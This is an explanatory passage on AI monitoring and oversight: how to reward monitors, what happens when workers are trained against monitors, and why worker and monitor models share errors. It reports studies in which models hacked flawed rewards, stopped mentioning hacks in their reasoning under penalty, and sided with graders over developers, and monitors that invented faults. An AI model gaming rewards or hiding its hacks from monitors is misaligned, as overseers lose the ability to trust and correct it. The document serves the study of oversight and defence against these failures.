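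But an AI worker also makes errors of its own. If the monitor objects to one of these in an item with no planted error, a rule that rewards it only for finding planted errors would penalise it for a correct objection. The developer therefore needs a trusted judge to check any objection to an item with no planted error before scoring it.

The planted errors also have to look like real ones. A monitor that trains on four types of inserted error may learn to recognise those four types and little else. If the inserted text has a telltale feature, such as a different style, the monitor can earn its reward by looking for that feature instead of the error. Planting errors in live work requires a safeguard. If an approval gate lets through a planted command to delete a shared branch, something else must stop the command from running.

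### Random review of approved work

A developer can also look for the real errors that a monitor missed. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the monitor flags, along with a random share of those it approves. The judge could be a person or a more expensive AI process. The system draws the sample after the monitor gives its verdict and doesn't reveal which answers are in it. The monitor can then lose reward for missing an error, so it can no longer avoid penalties by flagging nothing. The re-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat worked on a similar principle. This kind of review could also supply the evidence that Bova et al.'s payment scheme needs.

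The reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors get through. If the judge reviews 5% of approved answers, each error it finds stands for about 20. Three errors in a sample of 500 would suggest about 60 among 10,000 approved answers. The estimate is rough because finding one more or one fewer error would change it by 20. It also depends on the judge's verdicts, so it leaves out any errors the judge misses.

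If another AI monitor judges the first, something still has to check the second. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analyses a chain of self-interested guardians in which each watches the next. He concludes that no one will guard the guardians if neighbours can make corrupt bargains and rewards and punishments are limited. At some point the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on another monitor's incentives, such as a program that runs tests.

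### Invented faults and silence

Rewarding catches encourages a monitor to object, and penalising false alarms encourages it to stay silent. If silence earns nothing, an objection pays on average when the monitor's estimate of the chance of an error is higher than

false-alarm penalty / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

With a reward of 1 for a catch and a penalty of 0.5 for a false alarm, the monitor should object when it is more than 33% sure that something is wrong. This threshold differs widely between two of the reward tables that Agarwal and colleagues used. If every objection to a wrong program counts as a catch and every objection to a correct one as a false alarm, the threshold is about 22% under their table for encouraging audits and about 71% under the one for avoiding false alarms.

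Developers can use the formula to match the rewards to the principal's interests. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a false alarm, they can make the reward for catching an error four times the penalty for a false alarm. The monitor will then object whenever it is more than 20% sure there is an error.

Too many false alarms also weaken deterrence. Once audits can be wrong, the worker gains by behaving well only if

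share of bad work penalised − share of good work penalised > gain / gap

In the running example the right-hand side is 0.2. A monitor that gets 80% of bad work and 70% of good work penalised fails this test, because the difference is only 0.1. The worker may as well take the shortcut, since it will probably lose reward either way. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* similarly argues that weak penalties for wrongful arrest lead to poorer investigations and so to more crime. In the basic inspection game a lower false-alarm penalty always improved the worker's behaviour, but that was because audits never made mistakes.

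If the judge makes mistakes, a monitor can gain reward from pointless objections. Suppose the judge wrongly condemns 10% of good work and the monitor collects a catch reward each time. With the example's penalty of 0.5 and audit cost of 0.1, any catch reward above 5.5 makes flagging everything worthwhile, even if the worker never makes an error. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) treat framing innocent people as a form of corruption in law enforcement, alongside bribery and extortion. An AI monitor can end up framing the worker without intending to, if training has rewarded objections that merely sound right.

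OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) reported that longer critiques from its code critics were more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. The paper asked readers to compare a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that only raises two minor quibbles. A reward based only on whether the critique mentions the serious bug would favour the first, however many false claims the critic added. OpenAI told its contractors to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided trivial complaints. It reported that people working with the critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the critic did by itself.

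Newer methods try to reward the content of an objection without a person reading each one. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 does this by checking whether the reported faults exist. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead rewards a critique for its effect. A model revises its answer several times in response to the critique, and the critic's reward is the share of revisions preferred to the original, so seven preferred revisions out of ten give a reward of 0.7. An invented fault should earn little, because correcting something that was never wrong seldom improves an answer.

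This reward depends on whoever compares the answers. If they favour polished writing, the critic will learn to ask for polish, and the monitor will again share the worker's flawed objective. A critique could also earn credit just for prompting another attempt. *RefCritic* (2025) reduces the first danger by combining two rewards, one for correctly judging whether a solution is right and one for helping the other model improve it. The paper reports that training the critic to imitate good critiques did not make its own thorough, but reinforcement learning with both rewards made them deeper and more useful. On a test of mathematical solutions, the critic could also identify the step that contained the error, although it had not been trained on labels for individual steps.

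For code, a developer can ask the monitor to write a test that demonstrates the bug, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The monitor then earns nothing for an invented bug unless the program fails the test, and running the test on a program known to be correct shows whether the test itself is wrong. Many errors that matter to a principal can't be tested this way. For example, no program can establish whether the user who asked for a branch clean-up meant to include the shared server, so a judge still has to decide whether the monitor's objection is reasonable or invented.

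## What happens when the worker is trained to satisfy its monitor?

When a monitor raises good objections, the developer can use them only to watch the worker, so that someone can repair the damage or fix its cause. The developer can also use them in training, to reward and penalise the worker. Training looks more efficient because it acts on the worker directly, but it only discourages work that the monitor objects to. The worker may learn to make fewer errors or to make errors that the monitor doesn't see.

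In an invented example, a worker makes errors in 100 of 1,000 pieces of work, and its monitor catches 80 of the 100. The developer then penalises the worker each time the monitor flags its work, until the monitor stops flagging it.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After, if correct work replaces all the caught errors | 0 | 20 | 20 |
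| After, if missed errors replace half of them | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| After, if missed errors replace all of them | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The alarms fall to zero in all three cases, so a developer who looks only at the alarms can't tell a fivefold improvement from no improvement.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a worker that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. In the inspection game example, shortcuts increased the worker's average reward only if the monitor caught less than 20% of them. Suppose the monitor catches 30% at first, but the worker's shortcuts become harder to spot during training until the monitor catches only 15%. The same penalty then no longer deters shortcuts, so more training can make a worker less safe.

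### Informed oversight

A more capable monitor won't always solve this, because the monitor may lack something other than capability. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "informed oversight problem" for cases where an overseer has to reward another system's work without knowing everything that went into it. *Informed oversight*, a wiki article by jessicat (2016), illustrates the problem with Sudoku.

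A Sudoku puzzle with very few clues can have many solutions. In this example, the worker submits only some of the squares, and the principal wants them to belong to a complete solution. The monitor is better at Sudoku and can easily solve the puzzle, but its solution will probably differ from the worker's, and a difference doesn't show that the worker is wrong. The monitor can reject submissions that break a rule, such as those with two sevens in one row. It can't tell which of the remaining submissions can be extended to a full solution, so it has to give them all the same score. A worker that guesses plausible squares therefore scores as well as one that solves the puzzle.

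The example assumes that the monitor doesn't have enough computation to search for a solution that fits the worker's squares. The problem is harder to avoid in another of jessicat's examples, which uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards but impractical to reverse. The worker has to hand in a result that came from an input starting with 111. It can choose such an input and run the calculation, but a monitor that sees only the result can't work out what input it came from, even if the monitor is much more intelligent than the worker.

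The article also gives a condition under which training against a monitor is safe. From the worker's point of view, earning the monitor's reward amounts to serving the principal if

monitor's score for the work = best estimate of the work's value to the principal, given everything the worker knows

The monitor can still make mistakes under this condition, as long as the worker can't predict them. In the Sudoku example, the worker knows whether it solved the puzzle, so it can predict exactly when the monitor's score will be too high. A coding agent may also be able to predict the monitor's mistakes if it knows that it never tested a case its program should handle.

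One remedy is to give the monitor the worker's knowledge. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, by Saunders, reports that Christiano considered rewarding the worker for the sum of two scores, one for its action and one for how informative its explanation is. Saunders objects that a good explanation can lower the action's score. If the action scores 0.9 without an explanation and 0.5 with one, a bonus of 0.3 for the explanation doesn't make up the difference. OpenAI's confessions avoid this problem by rewarding the report separately from the task.

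### Penalising the written reasoning

Today's models already write something like an explanation in their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalise a model when it writes that it is about to take a shortcut.

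Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a worker to satisfy its monitor in 2025, and several other groups have since done the same. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) summarises their finding that pressure from a monitor can make the worker's reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

Google later observed the effect by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated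 with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed hacks may have fallen much less. If hacks increased in step with the features of the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the number of hacks had risen by about a quarter.

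In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about its hacks, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which might have grown anyway as the model learned what earned reward.

Such accidents don't always do measurable damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) examined several of the company's models whose reasoning had accidentally affected their rewards. It found no clear loss in how well a monitor could use the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern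 raised by news of the accidents. OpenAI still expects the reasoning to become less informative under enough pressure, so its result may differ from Google's because of how strong the pressure was and how long it lasted.

### When nobody penalises the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will be informative. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models from OpenAI and NVIDIA on three tasks. For each task they trained one copy with a correct reward and another with a flawed reward that favoured the wrong behaviour:

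- **Length.** The instruction set a maximum number of words, but the flawed reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging.** The model scored two answers that people had liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. The flawed reward paid for preferring Gemini's.
- **Coding.** The flawed reward paid only for programs that passed some of the tests and failed at least one.

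On average, copies hacked 5% of the time when trained with the correct reward and 87% of the time when trained with the flawed one. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna read the task and the model's reasoning, but not the final output. It flagged only 18% of the runs in which the model hacked, even though the training had never rewarded or penalised the reasoning. Some models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the word limit, then wrote up to three times as many words as the instruction allowed.

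Yan and Hewitt think this happens because a model reasons mostly about what is in its instructions, while training changes what it produces. Baum likewise concludes that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. The rewards here were unusually perverse because a fully correct program earned nothing. A milder flaw might leave different traces. The monitor's task was also harder than it needed to be, since a simple word count would have caught every overlong answer.

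Yan and Hewitt recovered some of the lost information. They showed a language model samples of the worker's outputs, along with the reward each had earned, and had it guess what the reward was really for. They then added the guess to the worker's instructions during training. The worker began to mention the flawed reward in its reasoning, which raised the monitor's scores by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method makes hacking easier to see but isn't designed to stop it.

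### Siding with the grader

A worker that satisfies its monitor may have learned to do good work or to do whatever the monitor rewards. The two look the same as long as the monitor rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how much its behaviour shifted to match.

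Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish. A model that cares only about the leadership's wishes should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership wants the task finished. A model that follows the grader should break it more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing.

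The researchers applied this test to different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

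The same trend appeared with preferences that have no moral weight, such as a preference between two equivalent ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later training stages sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

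The o3 results come from a single training run, and safety training might have changed them. But *Why do models task game* (2026) reports a similar dependence in another company's model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. Whether it games a task depends in part on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

When a developer penalises a worker through its monitor, the penalty may change only the worker's beliefs about what the monitor penalises. The worker would then behave well where it expects that monitor to check it, but might not elsewhere. The usual remedy is to add training cases where the grader and the developer would prefer different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work, because a worker that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward on the new cases too. A mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) even predicts that,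 for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

### Keeping one monitor out of training

The most direct response is to have at least one monitor whose verdicts never affect the worker's reward. Google and OpenAI both aim to keep verdicts on the worker's written reasoning out of its reward, and Google's comparison run supports this approach. The rule is apparently hard to follow. Besides the cases at Google and OpenAI, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to pressure from the reward in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident there.

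A monitor may gradually become less effective even if it is never used in training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists several possible causes, including penalties for long reasoning, indirect pressure from other stages of training, and larger models that rely less on written reasoning. Developers can also select for a worker that satisfies the monitor without using the monitor in training, for example by training twenty versions and releasing the one with the fewest alarms. Using an alarm to find and fix a faulty test should do less damage, because the fix removes the reward for the error itself.

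A monitor kept out of training can also help check the one used in training. Suppose both flag 8% of the work at first. If the training monitor flags 0.5% after training and the held-out monitor still flags 6%, the worker has mostly learned to satisfy the training monitor, and most of its errors remain. If both rates fall together, the improvement is more likely to be real, provided the two monitors don't overlook the same things.

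### Checking outcomes and retraining the monitor

A developer can instead reward the worker for outcomes verified by something other than the monitor. The gap between 5% and 87% in Yan and Hewitt's experiment suggests that results depend heavily on a correct reward. But the researchers chose tasks where they could compute the right answer, and they regard perfect verification of complex tasks as infeasible, so the experiment doesn't prove that developers can build such a reward.

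Sometimes the developer can make an outcome checkable by requiring the worker to submit more. A worker that has to submit the whole Sudoku grid can't earn reward for a dead end, since anyone can check a full grid. For the branch clean-up, a program could compare the server's branches before and after the run and penalise the loss of any branch the user hadn't named. It would catch the deletion however the worker described it. No such program exists to check whether a summary is misleading or whether a design will cause trouble next year.

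The remaining option is to retrain the monitor as the worker changes, so that it learns to recognise the errors it has started to miss. The joint training by Agarwal and colleagues offers some support for this. Wrong programs fell by more than half, though much of the drop came from the worker declining more problems. The count of wrong programs came from the benchmark's tests, so the decrease wasn't just a change in what the monitor noticed.

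Most work comes without such tests, so a monitor can learn only from the misses that somebody finds, for instance by reviewing a random sample of approved work. Meanwhile, the worker keeps changing. Baum accepts that a better monitor can help but sees retraining as a cat-and-mouse game, in which even one loss may be unacceptable if the AI is capable enough to cause major harm. Occasional misses are more tolerable for ordinary coding errors, where a miss usually means some repair work.

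## Do worker and monitor make different mistakes?

Even a monitor rewarded perfectly for accurate checking would approve some bad work, because it can only object to errors it recognises. Suppose the worker in the branch clean-up wrongly believes that its command will delete only local branches. If the monitor believes this too, it will approve the command. The same gap in knowledge or the same misreading of the request is enough to cause a shared error, even without collusion or a monitor's bias towards its own work.

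A second check is therefore most useful when the checker and the worker make different mistakes. Engineers relied on such differences for critical software in the 1980s, and an experiment from that time is still the classic warning about doing so.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs in the wing-flap controls of its A310 for this reason.

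Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a program they trusted.

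Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. As far as anyone knows, the students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a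 problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove one-off slips but leave common misconceptions.

They cautioned that they had studied only one small program, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Their result meant only that it could be less reliable than the theory predicted.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which wrote one program. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

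Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle often contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous. The same mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

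Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. More than half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. But a group fails whenever two of its members fail on the same input, so voting can't remove errors that programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit when they tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When a single model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages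 or instructions.

### How often both models accept an error

One number about each model and one about the pair are enough to calculate how many errors get past both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

share of false claims both accept = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

where p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first part of the formula is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second part is the extra overlap from the models' tendency to fail on the same claims, and it disappears when r is zero.

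Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, that rate rises by 0.26 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 1.7 percentage points, to 2.2%, where 0.3 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two models' errors. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts only 5% of false claims.

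| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the shared error to the better model's error rate. At a correlation of 0.26, the two models disagree on about 56% of the better model's errors, so comparing their answers misses the other 44%.

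The formula also shows that testing the monitor by itself can understate how often it misses the worker's errors. Say the worker is the model that accepts 10% of false claims, and the monitor is the one that accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the worker accepts 100, and the monitor also accepts 22 of those. The monitor therefore misses 22% of this worker's errors, more than four times the 5% a developer would have measured on false claims in general.

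### Stronger models make more similar errors

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

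When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they are likely to agree more often than random guessers would, because question writers try to make some of the wrong answers tempting. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that the models are different. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

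Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. This gave too little credit to models stronger than the judge and too much to weaker ones, especially those from the judge's company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. A monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the worker's would have both problems, though one that follows the worker's reasoning might do better.

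In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), 39 models wrote free-text answers to thousands of difficult questions, and nine judge models decided, without an answer key, whether the answers were right. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. Their measure corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated.

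The judges favoured models that resembled them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

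Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Strong models get only the hard questions wrong, but this doesn't seem to explain much of the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They acknowledge that their results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes lenient marking would require making a model less similar without also making it worse.

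### Do different model families help?

Many developers choose a monitor from a different model family than the worker, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets. These covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive.

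The researchers read each model's judgement with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They used mass-mean probes, which compare the activity with the averages for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which use logistic regression.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
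| False claims both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but hardly changed how many errors they shared. One reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of the shared error, and the rest is the overlap that two imperfect models would have by chance. Another reason is that two of the five families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs shared about one percentage point less error with one kind of probe and no less with the other.

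Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% shared error to 29%. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors could backfire. On the simple facts, the models in that pair were weaker, so they both accepted the same 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. A developer would learn more by testing a particular pair on tasks like the worker's than by checking which companies made the models.

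In a study of 37 models by Lu and colleagues, monitors improved results more when they checked solutions from another model family than from their own. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) likewise found that models checking answers to questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even in a fresh context with the authorship hidden.

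These results may be compatible. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models the same fixed claims and let neither reason about them. Lu and colleagues had the monitor read the worker's whole solution, so familiar but faulty reasoning could mislead it. That is closer to how developers use monitors, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated in that setting. A monitor from a different model family is probably a sensible default for checking written reasoning, but using one doesn't justify assuming that its errors are independent of the worker's.

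### Checking pairs of opposite claims

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are false, and in real use nobody knows that. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without this knowledge, by asking both models about pairs of opposite claims.

In one pair, the first claim is that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the second is that it is larger. Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. We can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for how often the models make the same error.

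The check can reveal far fewer shared errors than the models make. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those, they also accept the true claim, so the check reveals the error. In the other four, they both reject the true claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. The check misses these four errors because the models' answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

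Analyzing the models' answers alone cannot reveal the flips they share. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are the same as they would be if sixty-one really were larger and both models were right. Telling these cases apart requires information about the numbers themselves.

How much the check reveals depends on the models. Using the models' own yes-or-no outputs, it found between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, partly because the models answered yes too often. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to between 30% and 78%. With mass-mean probes on the reading-comprehension questions, the check found only 5%, and 73% of the shared errors were flips. A model that has learned to answer consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the check is likely to find the fewest shared errors in the models that developers would prefer to use.

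The check also needs pairs of claims that are true opposites. For the branch clean-up, a developer could ask about "this command affects only the user's own branches" and "this command affects branches that other people use", but both claims could be false if the command affects no branches. If both claims in a badly written pair are true, the check will report an error that doesn't exist.

### Panels of judges

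If one monitor shares too many of the worker's errors, a developer might add several more and let them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human readers had chosen.

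A formula from survey statistics converts the judges' correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges soon helps very little, because the result approaches 1 / r as n grows. At this correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

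The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. On 51 of the 1,000 pairs every judge was wrong, so no way of counting votes could have chosen the right answer.

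Choosing judges from different families hardly helped here either. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from two different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges.

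Some of these "errors" are debatable, since the human readers often disagreed with each other. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 votes. The comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs the right answers to find out which judge is best.

A panel of judges can still be useful when its members make similar mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every one of its members. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding another set of instructions for a model already on the panel.

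The 16 judgements that the Nemotron system used to accept an olympiad proof came from two versions of one model, so they probably provided much less evidence than 16 independent opinions would. Repeated judgements from one model can correct random slips, but not an error the model makes every time.

### More accurate or more different?

A developer who can make only one change to a monitor may have to choose between making it more accurate and making its errors less like the worker's. The formula for shared errors gives a rough comparison of the two options. In this table, the worker accepts 10% of false claims, and the monitor starts with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.36.

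| Change to the monitor | Error rate | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 8% | 0.26 | 2.9% |
| Same family, twice as accurate | 2.5% | 0.36 | 1.9% |

A monitor from a different model family loses its advantage if its error rate is three percentage points higher than that of a monitor from the worker's own family. Halving the error rate helps more than changing family, although it may also be much harder.

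The probe experiments support the case for accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' outputs so that their rate of yes answers matched that of mass-mean probes. Replacing the adjusted outputs with the probes reduced shared error from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. Gorbett and colleagues also tested several ways to find the shared errors among claims that two mass-mean probes had accepted. The more accurate logistic probes worked best, outperforming a detector trained specifically to find shared errors.

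A more accurate monitor may not exist. Developers often want their strongest model to do the work, which leaves a weaker model, or another copy of the same one, to check it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, found that three models all caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than in solutions by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a checker, Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. So a monitor that works well now may miss more errors if the developer upgrades the worker but not the monitor.

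### Giving the monitor different information

Two copies of a model can reach different conclusions if one sees evidence the other did not use. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this on long office tasks, such as preparing financial reports from a folder of files. The worker and the monitor were always the same model, so the monitor had no extra knowledge.

Claude Opus 4.8 first attempted each task ten times. When all ten attempts at tasks in banking, law and consulting agreed on a value, it was still wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. A vote would therefore have kept the shared errors and discarded many correct minority answers.

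The monitor in VeriHarness checks the attempts against the source files instead of voting. One process searches for evidence to settle the points on which the attempts disagree. Another tries to disprove the points on which they all agree, by recalculating figures or looking for requirements that every attempt overlooked. In one worked example, two attempts use a draft report and give a company's revenue as 100 million, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. All three label the figure as dollars. The first process finds that the final report replaced the draft, and the second finds that the currency should be euros.

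Choosing the best attempt this way raised scores by 4.4 percentage points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 with Claude Opus 4.8, averaged over five benchmarks. Letting the monitor also correct the chosen attempt raised the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. A monitor with the same files and tools, but without the two-part procedure or the library of common mistakes, achieved only about half of the gain from choosing.

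These gains are moderate and many errors remained, but they came without a stronger model or one from a different family. This suggests that some shared errors occur because neither model looked up the relevant facts. For the branch clean-up, a monitor could check the server to see who last changed each branch before approving the deletion. Hiding the worker's explanations from the monitor, as Claude Code does, stops the monitor from adopting the worker's false claims, but it doesn't give the monitor the missing fact.

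### Tests and proofs

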